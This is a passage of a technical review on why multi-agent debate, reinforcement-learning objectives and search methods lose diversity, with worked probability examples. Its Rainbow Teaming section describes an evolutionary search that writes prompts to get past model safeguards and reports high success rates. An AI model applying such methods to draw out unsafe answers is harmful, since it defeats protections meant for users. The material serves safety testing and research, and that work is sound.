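Discussion hardly improved accuracy, but it made all three agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

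Agents often accepted a new answer before working through the argument for it. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the other messages. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 13% to 35% under reflection. Much of the reasoning they wrote afterwards therefore justified a choice they had already made. The reasoning in the messages still mattered, and in Qwen it had more than twice the influence of the bare answers.

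Agreement is good evidence only if the agents could have erred separately. The effective number of voters expresses this as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' correctness. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one agent's correctness (1 or 0) has variance σ², the average over n independent agents has variance σ²/n. With correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as for n_eff independent agents. Three agents with ρ = 0.5 therefore count as 1.5. Adding more agents helps little, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand agents count as fewer than two.

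Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round discussions. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after discussion (a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97), compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. Between 94% and 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous after discussion, compared with about 36% after reflection.

Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time on questions with two options. When all three agree, they are right 93% of the time if they answer independently, but only 70% of the time if they always give the same answer. An overseer who sees only the final answers can't tell these cases apart, so the answers from before the discussion are worth saving. *HCP-MAD* (2026) uses such first answers from two different models and finds that agreement between them is a good sign that an answer is correct.

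The effective number of voters does not show whether agents agree on right answers or wrong ones. A group whose discussion always corrected its mistaken members would also count as a single voter, so the rise in unanimous wrong answers matters as separate evidence. The tests covered only three small models and one form of discussion, so the figures may differ for larger models.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that discussion can also make teams lose correct answers. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of difficult questions, with each team made up of ten copies of the same model. In four of the six combinations of model and question set, discussion was significantly less accurate than the better of two controls. Agents in one control revised their answers alone, and agents in the other read reasoning about unrelated problems.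 The other two combinations showed no clear difference. Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone.

The worst case was Ministral-3-8B on mathematics, where it scored 20.7% after discussion and 48.3% when its agents revised alone. At least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote usually failed to select it. Agreement was lower with discussion than without it, so the agents were not collapsing onto one answer. Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time, apparently because they handled the longer prompts poorly. With Qwen and Llama, discussion increased agreement without improving accuracy, as expected.

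### Why discussion need not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical reason for these small gains, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates it. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After each round, every agent adds one count for each answer it has seen, including its own.

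Suppose three identical agents start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so each has a 40% chance of being right. On average, 1.2 of their three answers will be right. Adding the three answers to each agent's counts gives the right answer an average of 3.2 out of 8, which is still 40%. The chance rises to 62.5% if all three are right and falls to 25% if all three are wrong, but these changes cancel out over many discussions.

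A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Any one discussion can drift far towards one answer, but discussion does not raise an agent's average chance of being right. A majority vote on the first answers can still improve accuracy. For example, if three agents are independently right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that all agents start with the same beliefs, see every answer and give each one equal weight, however good the argument for it. Batra and colleagues found that real agents respond to reasoning, so discussion could raise accuracy if good arguments persuaded them more than bad ones. The small gains in that study suggest that any such advantage was slight. The result does not apply to adversarial debate, which depends on the judge treating good and bad arguments differently.

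Zhu and colleagues reply that varied starting answers can help even if the discussion works as before. Their method samples more answers than it needs, then picks a starting set with as many different answers as possible. Suppose one of ten sampled answers is right and the other nine are split between two wrong answers. Three samples drawn at random would include the right answer 30% of the time, while picking three different answers would always include it.

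But variety can also remove a correct majority. Suppose six of ten answers are right and the other four are divided between two wrong ones. If three answers are picked at random, most of them will be right two-thirds of the time. If the three must all differ, only one can be right, so the right answer never has a majority. The proof that varied starts help rules out this case by assuming that the chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises.

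The agents also have to recognise a right answer when only one of them has it. Zhu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to teach agents to state how confident they are and to consider the others' confidence. If confidence tracks correctness, the agents no longer weight all answers equally, and their beliefs can move towards the right one. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat ordinary discussion and majority voting on six sets of questions.

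Making agents' first answers more random may not be enough by itself to keep them from adopting the most common answer. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, their Qwen agents disagreed more at the start. On mathematics, the agents then adopted the most common answer slightly more often than they had at 0.4.

### Semantic collapse in closed loops

Models that talk without a question to answer also tend to stay within a narrow range of meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information. They ran this three times for each of five models. The vocabulary kept growing, but the conversations stayed close in meaning to their starting point, with an average embedding distance of 0.192 between the first ten rounds and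 the last five hundred. Reddit discussions matched to model conversations by topic and length ranged more widely.

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention, including different prompts, more agents, models from several families and random disturbances, but none reliably restored variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave one model about 36 times the vocabulary, but its distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate conversations differ more, but only because each degenerated into different repeated nonsense.

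A single model that kept reading its own output showed a similar pattern, so interaction between agents may not be the cause. The researchers suggest that models tend to repeat whatever already dominates the conversation. In one Llama model, they found that components that copy earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on.

The evidence that conversations stay in a limited range is stronger than the evidence that the range shrinks. Distance from the start measures how far a conversation has moved, but a conversation can be varied without moving far. Within stretches of text, the normalised Vendi score fell by only 0.020. Most interventions had three runs per model and strict statistical thresholds, so the tests could have missed modest benefits.

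The experiment is also only indirect evidence about discussion and debate, where a question limits the subject and agents are supposed to settle on an answer. It applies more closely to open-ended tasks, such as having agents invent research ideas or test scenarios. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that when agents become more alike within each session, the final outputs of different sessions become more alike too. This follows only if the sessions converge on similar content, and the nonsense conversations show that each session can narrow while the differences between sessions grow.

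### Mixed teams

Combining different models may avoid the errors that copies of one model share. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In a team with one of each, discussion raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 57.8% in the initial vote to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. On common-sense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of every team, mixed or not.

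Wynn and colleagues also tested a team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents. Discussion lowered its accuracy from 62.4% to 59.4% on common-sense questions, from 65.8% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 90.2% to 87.8% on school mathematics. Adding the weaker Mistral agents reduced accuracy even before the discussion, since the team's initial votes were 3 to 17 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o-mini alone. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed teams likewise scored between the worst and the best single-model teams, and a mixed team only occasionally beat the best.

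*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) separates the effect of mixing models from the effect of letting them discuss. It compared discussion in 80 teams of small models with voting that used the same amount of computation. Discussion was 1.04 percentage points less accurate on average and was more accurate in only 83 of 320 comparisons. Accuracy depended on how strong the members were, and including more model families didn't help further after accounting for strength. But pooling votes from several different small models did substantially better than using the best one alone.

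A weak member may do less harm when a judge picks one answer than when the team votes, because the judge can ignore the weak member's answer. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge chose among answers from Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Claude Haiku. The chosen answers had an estimated win rate of 0.929, compared with 0.810 for a varied team of only strong models. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and their explanation, that a weak answer makes the best one stand out, needs testing.

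Mixing models may also help when judges confer. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of identical model judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, but no method of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy. The largest gain came from people who voted separately, with votes weighted by confidence. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

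## KL penalties, entropy bonuses and changed rewards

Under a weak KL penalty the optimal policy is narrow, so better optimization can't restore variety. Many researchers have therefore tried to change the objective, by adding penalties or bonuses or by altering the reward. These changes apply wherever a policy is trained on a reward, including red-teaming attackers and debaters, but not to search with a fixed generator. One way to compare them is to work out the distribution each would produce if training reached its optimum. We can do this for the earlier example, in which a model produces A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0.

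### What a KL penalty preserves

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty makes mode collapse impossible. They train a generator to write faulty reasoning steps and a process reward model to detect them, so the reward model would learn little from a generator that repeated one kind of fault. Their proof is that the exponential factor in the formula for the optimum is never zero, so every output that the reference model can produce keeps some probability.

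The proof is correct, but a positive probability can still be too small to matter. At β = 0.01, B appears about once in 33,000 samples. Juneja and colleagues gave both their KL penalty and an entropy bonus a weight of 0.01. Their generator gets a reward of 1 for a faulty step that fools the reward model and 0 for one that doesn't. If two faults were equally common before training, and one always fools the reward model while the other does so half the time, the optimal generator under these settings produces the first about 70 billion times as often as the second.

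The trained reward model kept missing errors in which a solution applied a theorem without checking its conditions, and the researchers suspect that the generator struggled to write such errors. Removing the entropy bonus lowered the accuracy of a model guided by the reward model from 85.2% to 80.9%, so the bonus evidently helped. However, this test did not measure how varied the generated errors were.

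A KL penalty helps more when the reference model is already good. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a network of points and trains a very small transformer on it. Several paths can connect the same two points, so a model can be accurate and still lose variety. Without a penalty, variety kept falling even after the model solved every training problem. With a penalty, a reasonably capable starting model kept more variety and did better on new problems, though it was sometimes less accurate. Both effects are expected because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's behavior, including its mistakes.

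A stronger penalty can also keep a model from improving. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics until its accuracy on a separate competition test peaked. They then continued training with different penalty strengths (β), using the model at its peak as the reference. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still declined, but later. With β at 1, it neither declined nor improved. Stronger penalties reduced the reverse KL divergence, which they act on directly, much more than the forward KL divergence. This suggests that the policy stayed within the range of outputs the reference model produced but covered less of it.

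### Penalties in the forward direction

The forward KL divergence penalizes a lost mode much more heavily than the reverse KL divergence does, so it is an obvious candidate for preserving variety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use it as a form of rehearsal. Before training, they sample several answers to each problem to identify the problems that the model almost always solves. On these problems, the model trains with a forward KL penalty instead of a reward, which keeps a stored correct answer from the original model probable. It trains on all other problems with reward alone.

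They tested the method on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. Models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. The forward KL penalty also kept several styles of solution, while the reverse penalty kept one.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that a forward penalty need not cover all the modes. When the same outputs receive both the reward and the forward penalty, the optimum is

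π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two outputs have equal rewards, their denominators are equal too, so A remains five times as likely as C whatever the value of β. A gap in rewards does less damage than under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, B keeps about 4% instead of 0.003%. But B's share shrinks almost in proportion to β, and at 0.001 it is only 0.4%.

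These two findings are compatible, because *The Choice of Divergence* applies the forward penalty only to problems the model already solves and the reward only to harder ones. No reward pulls the policy away from its old answers on the solved problems, and nothing directly protects variety on the harder ones. The method stores only one answer per problem, so it gives little direct protection to a second way of solving it. The gain may therefore come less from the direction of the penalty than from rehearsing old answers.

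Huang and colleagues rehearse old answers more directly, by adding one correct answer from the reference model to every group of samples and adjusting the update rule to account for it. Accuracy then kept improving in the setting where ordinary penalties had failed. The method also helps with finite sampling, because a solution that the policy has stopped producing can still receive updates.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the forward-KL idea within each group of samples. It gives each sampled answer a target share proportional to the exponential of its reward, then adds a loss that moves the policy's preferences towards these shares. On optimization puzzles such as route planning, the model's average solution quality was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%.

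These gains are in quality, and the method only loosely balances the answers' actual probabilities. It compares the average log-probability per token to avoid favouring short answers. If two 500-token solutions average −0.30 and −0.32, the method treats them as almost equally likely, although the policy produces the first about 22,000 times as often. An answer missing from the group also gets no share.

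### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform distribution as the reference. If there are N possible outputs and U gives each the same probability,

KL(π ‖ U) = log N − H(π).

Since log N is constant, adding αH(π) to the reward has the same effect as subtracting α KL(π ‖ U). Under a uniform reference, the ratio formula reduces to

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / α].

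With α = 0.01 and no other penalty, A and C each get 50%, but the reward gap still leaves B with only 0.002%.

A uniform reference also works poorly for language because nearly all possible texts are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. If a nonsense sequence earns 1 less than a good answer and α is 0.01, its probability at the optimum is only e⁻¹⁰⁰ times that of the good answer. Yet all the nonsense sequences together would be more than three million times as likely as any single good answer. Training that starts from a competent model never gets near this optimum, but the calculation shows why an entropy bonus usually needs to be small or to come with a KL penalty.

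Much of the randomness that an entropy bonus encourages is also in the wording. If each text belongs to one mode, the entropy of texts equals the entropy of modes plus the average entropy of texts within a mode. If a solution has twenty places where either of two words would do, choosing each word at random adds 20 log 2, or about 13.9, to the entropy. Choosing at random between two methods adds only log 2, or about 0.69. The bonus therefore rewards the synonyms twenty times as much as the second method. This fits the red-teaming result in which an entropy bonus mainly changed surface features.

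Random tokens can also spoil an answer. If the entropy bonus adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, about 39% of 500-token solutions will fail for this reason.

Some variants are designed to protect rare choices without rewarding randomness everywhere. PPO and GRPO use a rule called clipping, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction during an update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, sets separate limits for increases and decreases. Raising the limit on increases to 40% would let the rare token reach 1.4%.

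This kind of asymmetric clipping has not been enough to prevent narrowing. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that models trained with DAPO still had a lower pass@k than the base model. Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy decline under DAPO, and tried to correct it with KL penalties.

Other variants limit updates on tokens that are already likely and also have a large advantage, because by the covariance relation these tokens contribute most to the fall in entropy. But neither this nor asymmetric clipping changes which outputs get the highest reward, so a policy trained for long enough can still become narrow.

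### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, divide the KL penalty into two parts. The negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy minus its cross-entropy with the reference model, which is low when the policy's outputs are likely under that model. An ordinary penalty gives both parts the same weight. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight α and keep β for closeness to the reference. The optimum becomes

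π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(R(y)/α).

With β = 0.01 and α = 0.02, the ratio between any two outputs' probabilities is the square root of its value under the ordinary penalty. A is 2.2 times as likely as C instead of five times. A's share is 69%, C's is 31%, and B's rises from 0.003% to 0.4%. The method weakens both causes of collapse without removing either.

When α is larger than β, this objective equals an ordinary KL penalty of weight β plus an entropy bonus of weight α − β. Juneja and colleagues' two weights of 0.01 give exactly the example above. Slocum and colleagues' contributions are a much larger entropy weight than developers normally use and a version for DPO, which needs no reinforcement learning.

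Slocum and colleagues are mainly concerned with disagreement between people. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% another, and the reference model produces both equally often. Under an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.1, the optimal model raises this 4-to-1 ratio to the tenth power, making the majority's answer about a million times as likely as the minority's. Setting α to 1 would keep the ratio at 4 to 1. In practice, intermediate values of α worked best. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the training dataset, and Slocum and colleagues attribute much of this to random error, which a model should not reproduce.

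The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature for complete answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, without accounting for the tokens that follow, so it can make a poor answer more likely than a good one. Flattening the probabilities of complete answers keeps the answers in the same order, from most to least likely.

Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on preference data and having it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor. After ordinary DPO, the doctor often had the same name. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many non-words. Setting α/β to 2 increased variety by a similar amount with far less damage. The method also improved accuracy on difficult mathematics when the model could make several attempts. Quality still began to decline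 at high values of α/β.

### Raising the reward for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards so that all good outputs become equally likely. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold for what counts as good. Among the sampled outputs above it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every output above the threshold then receives

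R(z) + β log[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)].

Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards.

With a threshold of 0.95, A is the anchor and C receives a bonus of 0.01 × log 5, or about 0.016. The bonus exactly offsets C's lower reference probability, so at the optimum A and C each have a probability of 50%. B stays at 0.002%. With a threshold of 0.85, B also counts as good, and each output gets a third. Differences in reward above the threshold no longer matter.

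When the task was to pick 1 or 2 at random, many runs with MARA came close to an even split and still learned the required format. Ordinary training had usually produced models that gave only one of the two answers.

The results for open-ended chat were mixed. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward model and compared MARA with RLOO, the training algorithm MARA builds on. The table shows MARA with the penalty in each direction.

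| | Training reward | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA lost very little training reward and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. It also produced more distinct kinds of answer (though each of those figures is uncertain by about 0.25), but embedding diversity did not recover at all.

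One possible reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not modes. If one idea has a thousand good wordings and another has one, the first gets a thousand times as much probability. The drug design tests fit this explanation. In one task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but its molecules were no more varied in structure.

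### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for each outcome by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes get from receiving more updates. The method treats the divisor as a constant during each update, because otherwise the probabilities would cancel in the average reward and every policy would score the same.

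In practice, the method estimates each answer's probability from its share of the group of samples. Suppose a group of eight contains A six times and C twice, all with a reward of 1. Ordinary GRPO makes no update, because every reward equals the group average. Dividing each reward by the answer's estimated probability gives each A a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each C a reward of 1/0.25, or 4. The average is now 2, so the update makes C more likely and A less likely.

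Training converges when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. For A, B and C, that gives 34%, 31% and 34%. Small differences in reward therefore lead to small differences in probability, but the target also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every reward would make an outcome worth 0 almost as likely as one worth 1, though it would not change the optimum under a KL penalty. The method is therefore better suited to verifiable rewards of 0 and 1 than to reward model scores, which often have no natural zero.

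Sinha and colleagues tested it on three sets of reasoning puzzles with many valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that appeared in samples from each trained model.

| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| GRPO with inverse scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains in coverage among the repairs in this section, but they depend on the settings. With the same floor on the estimated probabilities, recovery on the causal puzzles was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64. The researchers attribute the variation to a trade-off between accurate estimates and stable updates, but that would not obviously make the middle group size the worst. Recovery measures only coverage, so it doesn't show whether a larger share of the samples was wrong.

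Developers also have to define which outputs count as the same outcome. Two essays are almost never identical, so if only identical essays counted as the same outcome, each essay in a group of eight would have an estimated probability of one eighth. Every reward would then be eight times larger, and GRPO's normalisation would remove that factor, so the method would have no effect. In the grid experiment, the policy continued to reach both end points but used only some of the paths to each.

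### Rewarding answers for being different

Another family of methods scores each answer partly by how much it differs from other answers to the same prompt, much as novelty rewards do for red-teaming attackers. These methods have no simple optimum like the ones above, because an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents DARLING, which multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so unusual nonsense still gets a low reward. After training on 10,000 chat prompts, DARLING models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters produced better and more varied responses than models trained with the comparison methods. They also beat GRPO models on both quality and variety when the researchers varied the sampling temperature, so extra randomness alone does not explain the gain.

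A later comparison was less favourable to DARLING. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which introduces a competing method called MoDA, applied DARLING to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With DARLING's own training recipe, embedding diversity rose from 0.164 to 0.229 and average accuracy on seven general tests stayed at about 63%. With MoDA's training data, diversity rose to 0.312 but accuracy fell to 57.9%.

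MoDA gives the model six numbered roles, with prompts as simple as "You are role 1." The six roles answer the same prompt, and their answers form one group. Each answer earns a diversity reward equal to its distance from the closest other answer, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and odd formatting. Users can include the role numbers to get varied answers or leave them out to get one normal answer.

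With Qwen3's reasoning stage turned off, MoDA training raised average embedding diversity from 0.164 to 0.419. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA-trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. Diversity rose much less, from 0.427 to 0.482, when measured with a classifier that checks whether answers differ in meaning. MoDA's training reward is an embedding distance, so the larger gain may partly reflect the model learning to score well on that kind of measure.

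Average accuracy on the general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. About 85% of this gain came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The original model scored 22.2% on TruthfulQA without reasoning but 64.9% with it, so some of the improvement may reflect better handling of the test format.

The loss of quality is clearer in the version with reasoning. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers, its embedding diversity rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied answers of all the versions tested but did much more damage, because accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

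A policy can satisfy a diversity reward without becoming fully varied, as one printed example shows. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles gave six different titles. The books' embeddings differed, but four of the titles contain "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*), and some of these novels seem doubtful answers to the question.

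### When the reward is wrong

B's lower reward may be a mistake. The table shows how much probability each objective gives B. All the weights are 0.01 except the entropy weight in Slocum and colleagues' method, which is 0.02.

| Objective | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, reverse | 83% | 0.003% | 17% |
| KL penalty, forward | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Entropy bonus alone | 50% | 0.002% | 50% |
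| Separate weights | 69% | 0.4% | 31% |
| MARA, threshold 0.95 | 50% | 0.002% | 50% |
| MARA, threshold 0.85 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 34% | 31% | 34% |

In the last two rows, the policy gives B about a third of the time, whether B is a good answer that the reward model has underrated or a subtly wrong one.

Spreading probability is especially risky when the reference model rarely produces the bad answers. Suppose a reward model gives the same high score to twenty good answers and five bad ones, and the bad ones make up 1% of what the reference model produces among these 25. Under an ordinary KL penalty, their share stays at 1%. Under MARA or inverse scaling it rises to 20%, and under separate weights with α/β = 2 it rises to about 5%. A low reference probability is sometimes a sign that an answer is wrong, and methods that equalise the probabilities of high-scoring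 outputs discard this information by design. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable modes if the reward does not penalise them enough.

The opposite can happen when the reward model greatly overrates a single answer. Suppose 25 answers are equally likely under the reference model, and the only bad one scores 0.1 higher than the rest. With β = 0.01, a policy trained with an ordinary KL penalty gives the bad answer 99.9% of the time. With MARA or inverse scaling, the policy gives it about 4% of the time. Spreading probability limits the damage from one large overestimate but increases the damage from many rare errors. Developers can find out which kind of error they have by having people check rare, high-scoring answers before training makes them common.

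## Population methods

The objectives compared above change what a single policy learns to produce. Population methods keep many candidates or models and let each compete only with similar ones, so that a strong one can't displace all the others. Independent search subtrees are a simple case. The idea is much older than language models. *TurboEvolve* (2026), a paper on program search, cites fitness sharing, a 1987 technique in which similar candidates split their reward.

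### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate it has found for each combination of features the user cares about. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the example of finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight.

Suppose a tester wants trivia questions that a model gets wrong, and scores each question by how often the model fails it. The tester chooses two features, topic and length, and splits each in two, making a grid of four cells. The algorithm generates some random questions, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one in each cell.

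| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Science | 0.4 | empty |

The algorithm then repeatedly picks a stored question at random, makes an altered copy, scores the copy and compares it only with any question already in its cell. Suppose the first copy is a long science question that scores 0.2. Its cell is empty, so the algorithm stores it, although every other stored question scores higher. The second copy, a short history question, scores 0.8, and the algorithm discards it because its cell already holds a question that scores 0.9. The third, a short science question, scores 0.6 and replaces one that scores 0.4. A search that kept the four best questions overall would now have two short history questions, two short science questions and no long ones.

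A stored candidate can also be a starting point for another cell, since a mediocre long question may be one edit away from an excellent short one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches for each cell. They also point out that a cell can stay empty because no candidate fits it or because the search didn't find one that does. An empty cell in a grid of tests is therefore weak evidence that the target has no fault there.

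### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) used MAP-Elites to write prompts that test a model's safeguards. Its grid crosses ten risk categories with ten prompt styles. In each round, the system picks a stored prompt and a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and a filter discards the result if its wording is too close to the original. The model being tested then answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps the prompt that led to the less safe answer.

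After 2,000 rounds, all 100 cells contained a prompt. GPT-4, acting as a separate evaluator, judged about 92% of the prompts successful against two Llama models and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Reusing stored candidates also helped on trivia questions. With a grid of topic, question word and length, the method filled 97% of the cells with an average score of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 when it wrote every question from scratch.

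Samvelyan and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to refuse the prompts from twelve such grids. The success rate of prompts from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the fine-tuned model reached 39%. All fifteen grids came from the same method and original target, so the three test grids probably resembled the training data. The model was therefore less robust than the 0.3% rate implies.

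### The limits of a grid

A grid guarantees variety only in the features that someone chose. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the wording filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts across many cells. Shared wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a measure where 1 means identical. A tester who looked only at the number of filled cells would have missed the repetition. Even with the filter, near-copies can get through if they came from different prompts, because the filter compares each prompt only with the one it came from.

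Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that this concentration is expected because high-performing solutions tend to have much in common even when their features differ. They use this similarity to find good solutions with fewer evaluations. For a tester, the similarity also means a hundred full cells may contain far fewer than a hundred distinct faults.

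The same judge also scores every cell. If it mistakes a certain kind of harmless answer for a harmful one, the search can fill the whole grid with prompts that lead to such answers. In a cybersecurity version of Rainbow Teaming, an automated judge marked every prompt as successful against all four targets, while human experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%. The choice of judge mattered much more when prompts had to draw out specific harmful behaviours. Out of 1,000 prompts, one classifier counted 66 successes and another counted 8.

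Each added feature multiplies the number of cells. With 2,000 rounds, a grid of 100 cells gets an average of 20 attempts per cell. A third feature with ten ranges would increase the grid to 1,000 cells and reduce the average to two attempts per cell. If the search chose cells at random, about 14% would get no attempts. Each attempt also requires the target to answer and the judge to make several comparisons.

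Later red-teaming methods relax different parts of this design. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several prompts in each cell, so a second fault with the same features no longer has to replace the first. Against one model it produced 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for the earlier approach. Much of that difference comes from the storage rule, since a grid of 100 cells with one prompt each can't hold more than 100 prompts. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the grid with species, which are groups of prompts with similar text, and uses them to determine which prompts the search can combine. Nobody has to choose features in advance, but what counts as different now depends on the similarity measure, which may fail to match prompts that use the same approach in different words.

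### Islands in program search

Island methods also don't require choosing features. They divide the candidates into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which uses islands. A language model writes programs for mathematical problems, and an automatic evaluator scores them.

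To create a program, FunSearch picks an island at random, shows the model two programs from it (usually good ones) and stores the new program on the same island. Every four hours, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

An unusual approach therefore has up to four hours to improve before it competes with the other islands. But the resets also reduce variety. With ten islands, the programs descend from at most five of the original islands after the first reset, and later resets can lower that number but not raise it. Islands delay convergence more than they prevent it, and FunSearch sometimes also needed many separate runs. One problem asks for the largest set of eight-dimensional vectors with no three in a line, and only four of 140 runs found the record set of 512. At that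 rate, a researcher would need about 24 runs for an even chance of finding it.

Later systems often combine islands with grids. AlphaEvolve, a program-search system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, draws on both techniques, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes using this type of search to find programs that shorten prompts. The search has six islands, each with its own grid of 48 cells, and regularly copies each island's best programs to its two neighbours. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a persistent AI agent runs each island and decides whether to use programs from elsewhere.

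### Do islands and grids improve the search?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) support each part of FunSearch. More recent tests are less favourable. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 search designs on twelve combinations of model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million generated programs. They started with a baseline that always modifies the best program found so far and built up step by step to OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve.

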